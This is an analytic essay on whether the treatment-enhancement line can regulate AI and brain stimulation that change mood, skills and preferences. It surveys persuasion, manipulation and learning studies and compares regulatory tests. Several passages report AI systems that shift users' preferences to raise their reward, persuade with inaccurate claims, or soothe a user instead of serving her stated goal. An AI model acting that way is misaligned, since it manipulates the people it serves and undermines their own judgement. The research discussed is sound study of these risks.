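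Where treatment should stop also depends on what depression is. Nautilus describes a disagreement between Schlaepfer and the American neurologist Helen Mayberg, who helped to develop brain stimulation for depression. Mayberg thinks that depression is an active mental pain, which her treatment takes away. This brings a patient from minus 10 to 0, and the rest is up to them. Schlaepfer thinks that the central problem is an inability to feel pleasure, so the treatment has to restore it. Treatment has a natural end at 0 if Mayberg is right, because there is no more pain to remove, but if Schlaepfer is right, the same stimulation that treats the illness could continue past 0.

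In *Researchers' Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement*, Kostick-Quenet, Kalwani and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 researchers who work on adaptive stimulation. Seventy per cent thought the technology could be used for enhancement, but all of them said that this should wait until scientists understand the brain better. One admitted to knowing something about diseased circuits but not much about normal ones. This lack of evidence is a good practical reason to stop near normal, but a line based on current knowledge will move as researchers learn more. Another interviewee remarked that work on depression and anxiety is already "enhancement of mood" in a way.

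Treatment can also go wrong without anyone aiming for enhancement. Nautilus retells the 1986 case of an American woman who had an electrode implanted to relieve chronic pain and could adjust the current herself. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Her diagnosis was real and her doctors had prescribed the device. She needed a limit on the dose and someone to monitor how she used it. A patient in Case C would need the same protection whether their mood was below or above normal.

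### Improving the person or the result

Thinking raises a different problem, because an AI system may be what Erler and Müller call a mere tool, which improves someone's work without improving the person. A simple check is to see what the person can do without the system.

Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, gives an extreme example based on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016. A DeepMind employee placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. Nyholm asks us to imagine that this man barely knew the game and was receiving the moves through a hidden earpiece. He would look like a genius to spectators, even though he would play like a beginner without the earpiece. Nyholm suggests that such a person behaves as if enhanced, but doesn't deserve the praise we would give to someone whose own ability had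 grown.

Some philosophers reply that the tool can become part of the person. According to the "extended mind" thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a notebook or computer can belong to someone's mind if it is always at hand, easy to consult and automatically trusted. If so, a student with a good enough AI assistant has become cleverer. But as Nyholm reports, Chalmers himself has argued that a program like ChatGPT may work too independently of its user to qualify. The requirement of automatic trust also has an awkward consequence, because a student who checks the assistant's summaries against the book would be less enhanced than one who believes whatever it writes.

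### Better practice, worse exams

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (PNAS, 2025), Bastani and colleagues tested what happens when students who have practised with AI lose access to it. Nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey practised mathematics in class and then sat an exam on the same material without AI. Some practised with only their books and notes. Others could use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window. A third group used a tutor version of GPT-4, which was instructed to give hints that teachers had helped prepare and not to give away the answer.

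If the average mark of the students without AI is set at 100, the results were:

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary chat version | 148 | 83 |
| Tutor version | 227 | About 100 |

The students with the ordinary version did 48 per cent better in practice and 17 per cent worse in the exam. Many had used it to get answers and so skipped the work that would have taught them something. They also didn't realise that they had learned less. Students with the tutor version did 127 per cent better in practice but no differently in the exam, so hints mostly prevented the harm but didn't measurably improve what students could do alone.

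GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. Better answers would probably raise practice marks further. They wouldn't help a student who copies them learn, and they might make copying more tempting.

The ordinary version doesn't fit easily on either side of the treatment-enhancement line. It didn't treat the students, because they weren't ill. It improved their work beyond what they could otherwise do, which sounds like enhancement, but it left them less able than their classmates. Sorting interventions into those that restore and those that improve leaves no label for one that raises a person's results while weakening the skill behind them. Calling the ordinary version a "mere tool" doesn't help much either, because a mere tool is supposed to leave its user unchanged.

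"Weakening" can mean losing an ability or developing it less than one otherwise would. The students in Turkey may not have lost any ability, but only learned less than they would have with their books. Nyholm similarly distinguishes people's basic potential for intelligence, which AI is unlikely to reduce any time soon, from how far they develop it. Using only a student's own past as the baseline could completely miss the harm of learning less, because a student can know more than last month and still be behind where they would have been. The right comparison is with how the student would have done without the AI. Anti-doping panels make the same kind of comparison when they estimate how healthy an athlete would be without a medical condition.

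### Which skills are worth keeping

Losing a skill isn't always bad. Erler and Müller imagine Theodore, who wants to save for retirement but doesn't want to learn about investing. If he leaves the decisions to a trustworthy adviser, human or artificial, his own investment skills will stay poor, and he can reasonably accept this to have time for things he enjoys more. They think moral decisions are different, because someone who always obeyed an AI adviser on serious moral questions, and could only repeat its reasons, would have failed to develop an important part of themselves.

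Erler and Müller's answer is better design. They discuss a proposal for an AI that questions its user, as Socrates did, to help them reason their way to a sounder opinion. The tutor version of GPT-4 worked in much the same way. A company could build both kinds of assistant from one model and give either to ill or healthy people.

In Case B, the study assistant's reminders are a bit like glasses. The student with ADHD may depend on them for life, but this does little harm if the reminders are always available and the student doesn't care about remembering appointments unaided. The summaries are riskier. If the course is meant to teach students to find the argument in a difficult text, a summary does the exercise for them, and either student may do worse in an exam without one.

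A school might apply the line by allowing the summaries for the student with ADHD as a treatment and banning them for the other student as an unfair advantage. If the summaries weaken reading, this rule would harm the student it was supposed to help while protecting the healthy one. But if the student with ADHD would otherwise give up on page two, a summary adds to what they learn, and the exemption makes sense.

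The diagnosis is some evidence about which of these is true, but the school could find out more directly. It could let each student use the assistant for a few weeks, then test them on an unfamiliar text without help and compare their results with those of similar students who had worked without the assistant. If the summaries proved harmful, the school could replace them with questions about each paragraph and leave the reminders on for both students.

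## Why preferences are the hardest case

A school can test whether an AI assistant has weakened a student's reading, but nobody can set a comparable test for what a person wants. In Case D, the user of a companion program stopped wanting to see friends or learn the cello. An examiner could confirm that the user lost those wishes, but not whether the user ought to have them.

### The argument from missing baselines

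The treatment-enhancement line fails for most preferences for a simple reason:

1. Treatment restores a healthy state and enhancement goes beyond it, so anyone who applies the line must know what the healthy state is.
2. Preferences have a healthy state only in a few unusual cases.
3. The line therefore can't classify most changes in what people want.

The first premise follows from the definitions, so the argument depends on the second. The usual baselines for telling treatment from enhancement work badly for preferences. Most adults want friends and many want children, but someone who prefers solitude or a childless life isn't ill, so the species norm is no guide. A population cut-off is worse, since wanting to practise the cello for six hours a day is very rare but isn't treated as an illness.

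Almost everyone would rather be cheerful than in despair, so mood has a better and a worse direction even if nobody knows exactly where normal lies. Preferences are harder to judge because some of them, such as wanting to see friends and wanting to talk to a program, don't fall on a single scale.

A person's preferences are also hard to identify. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research that separates passing urges from practical goals, commitments that are part of someone's identity, and general values. These can conflict, and they shift with age, hunger and circumstances. People often come to value an option more after choosing it. The wording of a question matters too, since people view a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. A doctor who wanted to restore someone's preferences would have to decide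 which preferences to restore, and from what point in the person's life.

### Desires that can be symptoms

Some desires do seem to be symptoms. Some people with Parkinson's disease start gambling compulsively after doctors prescribe drugs that imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. They may never have gambled before, and the urge often fades when the doctor lowers the dose or stops the drug. In these cases, doctors know what caused the urge, what the person was like before it, and how to try to reverse it.

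But a drug can also give people new desires that nobody wants to treat. Some patients on dopamine drugs have taken up painting with a passion they never had before. The cause and the break with the past are similar to those in patients who start gambling, but doctors worry about the gambling because it ruins people who can't stop.

Addiction works in much the same way. Doctors diagnose it from signs such as craving, failed attempts to stop and continued use despite harm, rather than from how much someone enjoys the drug. Treatment gives people back some control over whether they act on the desire. That control is a healthy state of a sort, but it doesn't depend on having the correct desires, and two people who recover from the same addiction may go on to want very different lives.

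Anorexia is harder, because patients often defend the wish not to eat as their own. Some say that being thin matters more to them than staying alive. Doctors still have good reasons to consider it an illness. Many patients have a distorted view of their own bodies, and starvation itself makes thinking more rigid, so the wish may weaken as they regain weight. A hunger striker also refuses food and accepts the risk of death, but has none of these problems. The wish not to eat is therefore a symptom only when something else has also gone wrong.

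These cases support the second premise because in each, doctors can point to a fault other than the desire itself. Without such a fault, the idea of a diseased preference becomes very vague. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles about using biomedical means to make people morally better. It found little discussion of how this differs from treating a pathological lack of morality, although one might expect that field to need the distinction most.

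### Four substitutes for health

A defender of the line could use the person's earlier preferences as the baseline instead of health. This works for the Parkinson's patient who began to gamble, but it works badly for a teenager who grows up or a gang member who comes to want a quiet life. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes preference change through learning or reasoning from "genuine" value change, after which the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. Suppose a law student spends a summer on a farm, learns nothing surprising about either career, and now wants to farm. The student may have grown or may have lost their way, and their earlier wishes can't settle which.

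Anti-doping officials would suggest a better comparison, between what a person wants now and what they would have wanted without the intervention. This excludes changes that come from ordinary growing up and shows, at least in principle, how much an AI system has influenced someone. But it doesn't show whether the influence was harmful. A chatbot that introduced a bored accountant to philosophy would have influenced them too, but not necessarily for the worse.

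The next candidate is consistency. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) stresses that people have meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Helping the smoker to quit would end the conflict, which looks a lot like treatment. But persuading the smoker to stop worrying about cancer would also end it. Fanatics can also have very consistent preferences, while a parent who loves both their job and their children may be perfectly well despite feeling torn every day.

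The last and most popular candidate is what people would want after reflecting with full information, no pressure and enough time. This would rule out many wants that depend on ignorance or haste. But Franklin and colleagues point out that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Someone who thinks their true wishes emerge in the heat of the moment has no reason to let a calmer version of themselves decide. People also reflect with the values they already have. The law student might have endorsed law after long thought before the summer on the farm, and might endorse farming just as sincerely afterwards. If an AI system had caused the change, the student could still endorse the result on reflection.

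### The diagnosis that psychiatrists withdrew

American psychiatrists listed homosexuality as a disorder until December 1973, and doctors treated it by trying to change their patients' desires. Some used years of talking therapy, and others paired pictures of men with electric shocks or drugs that caused nausea. There is no good evidence that these conversion practices change anyone's sexual orientation, and many people who went through them suffered depression, shame and suicidal thoughts.

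The evidence that homosexuality was a disorder had always been poor, partly because psychiatrists mostly studied gay men who were patients or prisoners. In 1957, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study of 30 gay and 30 straight men who were not in treatment. Experts who saw only the men's personality test results could not reliably tell which men were gay, and rated the two groups as equally well adjusted.

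After 1973, American psychiatrists kept a diagnosis for people who were distressed about being gay, and they dropped its successor only in 1987. This was a version of the consistency test. A man who desired men and wished he didn't had conflicting preferences, and after long reflection he might have asked a doctor to remove the desire. But men often wished to be straight because they were under threat of being arrested, fired or rejected by their families. The test could identify the conflict, but it gave no reason to change the shame instead of the desire.

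A defender of the line can rightly answer that psychiatrists corrected their mistake, as other doctors do. But the correction took a long time, and psychiatrists had no organ to examine that could have proved them wrong. A theory of disease based on survival and reproduction might even have supported the old label. Once doctors call a desire a disease, a patient who is content with it seems to lack insight, and forcing treatment on that patient can seem like care.

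### Conspiracy theories and extremism

AI systems can now change convictions that many people find alarming. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it with evidence that addressed their reasons. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect remained two months later.

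The journal *Science* later issued a warning about the study. The researchers had screened participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. They released corrected data in September 2026, and the main result still held. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced it in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

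The original team then tried to find out why the conversations work. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults. In one, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, but by only 1.4 points among people who talked to an AI about an unrelated subject. In the other, belief fell by 10.9 points after the usual conversation, but by only 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed a moderate one. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method works even when people think they are talking to a human.

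AI can also push people towards conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told AI models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, the models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

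The treatment-enhancement line can't separate these two uses of AI, because the participants weren't ill before or after either conversation. The important difference is that one AI moved people towards the truth. The facts give beliefs a baseline that most preferences lack, so we can justify correcting a false belief without calling it a disease.

Using AI to argue people out of a conspiracy theory therefore doesn't repeat the psychiatrists' error, as long as they can answer back and leave. Diagnosing the belief as an illness would come much closer to repeating it. Some conspiracies are real, and a patient who insisted that one was real would seem to confirm the diagnosis. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and confined them in hospitals on that basis.

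Extremism usually combines false beliefs with values, and correcting the beliefs sometimes helps with both. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a study in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in these theories and also made participants view Jews more favourably. But someone could accept every relevant fact and still want a country that excludes minorities. People can make strong moral arguments against that wish, and a state can punish anyone who acts on it violently, without treating it as a medical problem.

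### Changing what people want

It can be hard to tell whether an AI system has changed a person's beliefs or their preferences. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could win their support by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland, or by pressuring them into caring less about nature. A visit to the forest would probably change their mind in the first case but not in the second.

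Political persuasion often combines the two. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how well 19 AI models could persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The typical version of the AI moved people 9.4 points towards its side on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of features would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed. In the experiment that included a follow-up, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

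Some features mattered much more than others:

| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different training by its developer | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with software trained to predict what persuades people (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

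The most persuasive systems gave people more information, but it was not always accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

If the conversations persuaded people mainly by giving them information, they probably changed many beliefs and fewer underlying wants. Someone who comes to support a tax because they expect it to shorten hospital queues may have wanted shorter queues all along. The experiments can't confirm this because they measured only agreement with political opinions. They also tested conversations with paid strangers, so the small gain from tailoring arguments doesn't show what a companion program could do after a year of daily conversation.

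*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller experiment on moral judgement. In it, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for a milder or a stricter view without revealing its aim. On a nine-point scale, ratings the chatbot tried to lower fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found the chatbot no more convincing than one that discussed neutral subjects, so they probably didn't notice its influence.

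Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot pushed ratings in the same direction, high ones down and low ones up. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation, but a stronger design would also have pushed some high ratings up and some low ones down. People could also judge one manager less harshly without caring less about fairness. The experiment is an early sign that AI can change more than factual beliefs, and it needs repeating with more people.

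### An AI that shapes the wants it serves

Developers often train AI systems to satisfy people's preferences, which becomes a problem if the system can change those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. Each of the AI's actions can change both the world and the person's state of mind, and each state of mind has its own reward function, a rule that scores the AI's actions. The model is ambiguous about what the AI should do if no plan scores best under every reward function the person could come to have.

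In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob. Bob would currently score this at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would score every further showing at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total for three showings is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though he would have hated the idea beforehand.

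Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the AI can earn a higher average score in the second state than it ever could in the first, changing the person is always the best plan for an AI that looks far enough ahead, because the reward it gives up at first is fixed while the extra reward keeps growing. Making the AI short-sighted doesn't reliably help, since it could still favor clickbait, which gets attention now and loses people's trust later.

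Carroll and colleagues then compared eight answers to the question of whose preferences the AI should serve:

| The AI serves the preferences that the person... | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| has at each moment | It pays to change them, as with Bob |
| has at the end | Earlier objections don't count |
| has at the start | The person can't change their mind |
| would have had without the AI | The AI gives up on helping them to want better things |
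| has at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| has now, ignoring the future | Clickbait, and a less capable AI |
| has in one state of mind that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |
| could have in any state of mind, if none of them would rather the AI did nothing | The AI may have to do nothing |

Several of these answers resemble the substitutes for health. Serving the preferences someone has at the start can also make them unhappy, which is easy to overlook. Derek, another of the examples, longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

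Carroll and colleagues don't prove that a ninth answer is impossible, and they built their examples to expose weaknesses. But they assume that the AI knows everyone's preferences perfectly, so better data wouldn't remove the problem. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends and children whose wants are changing, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

There is some evidence that users' ordinary approval could reward the wrong kind of influence. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when there was a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions.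 Some people sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Such regret is useful evidence of harm, but people who have come to like the result won't feel it.

### The user who gave up the cello

The user in Case D doesn't regret anything. They were probably irritated at first when the companion program kept them from practising, but now they enjoy every evening. If the company had trained the program to maximise daily satisfaction, the year would count as a success. The program would have done to the user roughly what the AI did to Bob, without anyone at the company intending it.

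None of the substitute baselines settles whether this was damage. It was damage if we judge by the user's original wishes, but by that standard so was every other change of heart they have ever had. The company could estimate what users would have wanted without the program by randomly giving it to some people and not others, then asking both groups about their friends and hobbies a year later. This experiment would be well worth running, but it would show only what the program does to people on average, not whether this particular user would have given up the cello anyway, as many beginners do.

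Consistency even counts in the program's favour, because the user no longer has to choose between practising and relaxing. Reflection doesn't help much either, because the user would have rejected this future at the start but accepts it now.

The law has a similar gap. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, warned that a ban on distorting people's behaviour could miss AI systems that change preferences first and behaviour much later. The final version of the ban still refers to behaviour.

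The treatment-enhancement line would apply if the user tried to cut down and couldn't, or kept talking to the program while losing their job and their health. A doctor might then find something like an addiction, and restoring the user's self-control would be treatment. But the user in Case D is content and can stop. Diagnosing "companion dependence" merely because friends think the user is wasting their evenings would repeat the mistake psychiatrists made when they classified homosexuality as a disorder.

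A second user might start out wanting only to talk to their program. The program keeps encouraging them to go out, and after a year they see friends every week and enjoy playing the cello. Most people would be pleased for this user and worried about the first. Neither user was ill at the start or the end, so the line between treatment and enhancement gives no reason to treat the two programs differently.

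## Other tests, compared on the same cases

Other rules might distinguish the two companion programs without depending on whether the user is ill. They could require an AI system to get the user's consent, avoid manipulation or harm, give the user a way to undo the change, or put the user's interests before the company's.

### Consent

Under a consent test, an AI system may change people who understand what it is likely to do and agree to it. Officials then don't have to decide what a good life is. In their 2023 paper on the AI Act, Franklin and colleagues say that to make an informed decision, a person must understand the options and their consequences, have accurate information, be free from manipulation, and know how far the AI is influencing the choice.

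The user in Case D agreed to talk to a program, but nobody told them that a year of talking might lead them to give up the cello. They now approve of the result, but it is unclear whether a changed person's approval can count as consent. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. If her final approval is all that matters, the assistant can change her in any way that produces it.

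Ignoring her later views would also be a mistake, because she might have had good reasons to give up the diet. A sensible compromise is to count approval as permission for future changes but not for past ones. The user in Case D can agree to another year with the program if they know what the first year did. That doesn't mean they consented to the first year's changes, just as a patient can like the result of an operation they never agreed to. The compromise works only if the program hasn't undermined the user's judgement, so it needs a test for manipulation.

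### Manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion, by contrast, gives people reasons they can examine and reject. On this view, manipulation wrongs people even if it fails or happens to benefit them. A ban on it would therefore protect ill and healthy users equally, and officials could look for manipulative behaviour before a product went on sale.

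Detecting manipulation is harder. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a question about public policy, finance or health. Some then discussed it with an AI model that had a hidden goal, while others read cards that favoured one side. The researchers told some versions of the model to use manipulative techniques and others not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and could act on it, including with money.

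The model could manipulate when told to, and it could change beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. Results also varied by subject and country. An official checking a product therefore needs to look for techniques such as guilt trips in transcripts, to tell manipulation from good arguments, and also measure how much people change their minds. Both measurements should be made in the setting where people will use the product.

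Franklin and colleagues also suggest examining how a system works, by checking whether its training rewards it for changing people, whether it does so systematically rather than by chance, and whether people are unaware of how it influences them. They accept that manipulation needn't be secret, because someone can recognise a guilt trip and still give in. If the companion program in Case D hid nothing and was just truthful, warm and available every evening, an official might find no manipulation, even though the user's life had changed a great deal.

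### Harm

A harm test deals directly with what most people fear, but officials need to decide what to compare the outcome with. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) roughly defines an event as harming someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of well-being. The three accept that people will disagree about the default, and they consider it an advantage that their definition makes this disagreement explicit.

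One of their examples is a hospital AI that is better than doctors at finding brain tumours overall but misses one, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a doctor would probably have found. The hospital says using the AI was the best policy, so the family should compare the death only with other results possible under that policy. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) prefers to compare an action with a default action. It objects that comparing with a default level of well-being can make an action count as harmful when intuitively it isn't.

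Suppose the user in Case D rated their life at 6 out of 10 before using the companion program and 7 a year later, while similar people without the program went from 6 to 8. The program seems to have helped if the baseline is the user's earlier state, but to have done harm if the baseline is what would probably have happened without it. If the baseline is the population average, and that average is 7, the user is now typical.

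In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) apply a similar comparison to preferences. They estimate how users' preferences would have developed if a feed had shown random items, and call this the "natural" shift. They then compare how much users value what they choose now with how much they would have valued it after the natural shift. If someone rates angry political videos 9 out of 10 but would have rated them 3 after a random feed, the gap of 6 is a warning.

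In simulations, a feed trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 35 per cent worse than one that considered only immediate engagement. The immediate-engagement feed scored 40 per cent worse than one with a penalty for shifting preferences. The method is useful for deciding which feeds to investigate, but it can't show that a shift is bad.

### Reversibility and loyalty

A reversibility test favours changes that people can undo. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference an AI has induced is not the same as flourishing. People also need to be able to refuse, leave and revise their goals. Reversibility is a sensible precaution when nobody knows which preferences are best, because it lets people correct mistakes.

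Reversibility works better as a reason for lighter checks than as a condition that every change must meet. The user in Case D could delete the companion program tonight, but that option doesn't help someone who no longer wants to leave. The patient in Case C could have the stimulation turned down, but the depression may return if the level is too low. Some good changes, such as learning to read, are also hard to undo.

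A loyalty test requires an AI system to put its user's interests before the company's when they conflict, much as a lawyer must put a client's interests before their own. Officials could check what the company trained the system to do and how the company makes money. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, argues that funding AI through advertising creates the same incentives that degraded social media. In January 2026, OpenAI decided to introduce advertising on ChatGPT, which more than 100 million Europeans use.

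A loyalty test explains what is suspicious about Case D if the company trained the program to keep people talking. With this test, officials wouldn't have to decide whether the cello is better than conversation. But a perfectly loyal program would still have to work out what was in the user's interests, and an honest company could accidentally make a program with the same effect.

### Preferences about how preferences change

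In their 2022 paper, Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation. They argue that people care about how their preferences form as well as which ones they end up with, and call these concerns "preference-change preferences". Someone may be glad to love jazz but object if subliminal messages made them love it.

The paper draws on existing guidance about influence to suggest that acceptable influence should engage people's ability to reflect, serve their interests and help them pursue their own goals. By this test, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, while induced addiction is not.

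Franklin and colleagues also explain how a company can change preferences when it means only to change behaviour. People tend to like what is easy and what they already do. If talking to the companion program is easier than arranging to meet friends, the user may do it more often, come to like it more and then do it even more. So a company can't defend itself by saying it only made an option convenient.

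A companion program could ask users about these wishes at the start. A user might let it recommend books and argue about politics, but not make them care less about their friends. Officials could then object to the program in Case D without relying on their own view of friendship.

The other companion user, who now sees friends every week, originally wanted only to talk to the program. A strict rule against changing people's goals would forbid this improvement too, unless the user had said they would welcome encouragement. Preference-change preferences can also change, so a program could gradually make its user more willing to accept its influence. Franklin and colleagues leave the question of which changes the law should allow to later research. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers must understand why someone's moral preferences changed before deciding whether an AI should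 follow the new ones.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran turn some of these ideas into limits on an AI system. In their proposal, the system tries to improve a person's well-being over a whole period, but within five limits:

| Limit | What the AI system must do | The program in Case D |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between the person's urges, goals, commitments and values low | Passes, because the user no longer feels torn |
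| Reflective endorsement | Leave the person with few regrets at the end | Passes |
| Bounded influence | Keep the person's preferences close to a baseline | Probably fails |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid adding to factual errors that shape preferences | Passes, unless it misled the user about their friends |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep more options open when it is less sure what the person wants | Doubtful, because neglected friendships may end |

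Bounded influence matters most here. If Δ(*t*) is the gap at time *t* between the person's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline policy, the system must meet two conditions:

- Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every time, where δ is the largest gap allowed
- the sum of all the gaps ≤ *B*, the total "influence budget"

Suppose the companion program lowers the user's wish to see friends by half a point a month on a ten-point scale, and this wish would otherwise stay the same. The gap is 0.5 after one month, 1 after two and 2.5 after five. If δ is 2, the program breaks the limit in the fifth month. If *B* is 10, it exceeds the budget in the sixth, when the gaps add up to 10.5. A company could therefore notice the problem well before the end of the year.

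These conditions measure the size of a change but not its direction. A program that raised users' wish to see friends by half a point a month would break them as soon as one that lowered it at the same rate. The formula also compares average preferences, so if a program made half its users more sociable and the other half less sociable by the same amount, a company that averaged across all of them might find no gap.

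The baseline is also open to dispute. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Someone would then have to decide who is addicted, which brings back something like a diagnosis.

### Cognitive integrity and mental privacy

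The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposes a broader standard in *Why we turn to AI systems*. It defines "cognitive integrity" as people's capacity to direct their own attention, decisions, critical thinking and emotions, and to act on their own goals rather than being steered from outside. Influence is compatible with cognitive integrity if people can in principle notice it, judge it against their goals and contest it, and if the system doesn't exploit their cognitive weaknesses.

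CFG would have regulators ask whether a particular feature contributes to harm in a known way, rather than use diagnosis as the main threshold for regulation. A diagnosis usually comes after months or years of harm, and illnesses such as depression have many causes, so a company can always blame another one. In *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, CFG adds that everyone falls somewhere on a gradient of vulnerability, so protecting only certain groups leaves out people who are lonely or in crisis.

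This is a good argument for measuring dependence and lost skills early. But officials can't tell from a gradient where to intervene, and "their own goals" is ambiguous in Case D, where the program changed the goals. CFG recommends safety evaluations of how AI affects thinking and behaviour, which would at least provide evidence for setting a threshold.

Laws on brain data rarely limit changes to the mind itself. In 2024, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data, but a clinic could keep a patient's brain recordings private while setting the stimulation in Case C too high. These laws also wouldn't cover a chatbot that changes people through conversation without recording their brain activity. Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to protect brain activity as well as the information obtained from it. But the best-known ruling under the amendment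 concerned data. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered a company to delete brain recordings that its headset had made of a former senator.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental integrity and freedom of thought. According to CFG, freedom of thought includes protection from having one's opinions illegitimately altered. But these rights don't directly bind private companies, and courts have not yet turned them into clear standards for AI. Colarocco (2026) likewise argues in *Europe's AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed* that EU digital law was not designed to deal with cognitive manipulation and neurotechnology. Judges would also need a test for what makes an alteration illegitimate, such as lack of consent.

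### The tests side by side

Suppose that the chatbot in Case A is honest, the patient in Case C asks for a mood above normal, and the company in Case D trained its program to keep people talking. The table shows whom or what each test would allow:

| Test | A: mood chatbot | B: study assistant | C: mood above normal | D: companion program | What a regulator would measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
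| Treatment-enhancement line | Only the depressed user | Only the student with ADHD | No | No verdict | Diagnosis and distance from a healthy baseline |
| Consent | Both users | Both students, if they know the risk to their reading | Yes, if the patient can weigh the risks | No, because the user never agreed to the change | What users understood, and when |
| No manipulation | Both users | Both students | Yes | Yes, if the program was open and truthful | Techniques and their effects |
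| Likely harm | Both users, with checks for crises and overuse | Reminders, but summaries only if they don't weaken reading | Not without better evidence of safety | Depends on the baseline | Outcomes against a comparison group |
| Reversibility | Both users | Both students, though catching up takes time | Yes, if turning the stimulation down reverses the effects | Doubtful, because the user may not want to leave | What happens when people stop |
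| Loyalty | Both users, if it aims to help them recover | Both students, if it aims to teach | Yes, if it serves the patient's interests | No | Training goals, income and internal tests |

Only the treatment-enhancement line separates the two users in Case A and the two students in Case B. The other tests could still lead to different results for two people, for example if one of them didn't understand the risks, but a diagnosis wouldn't determine the result.

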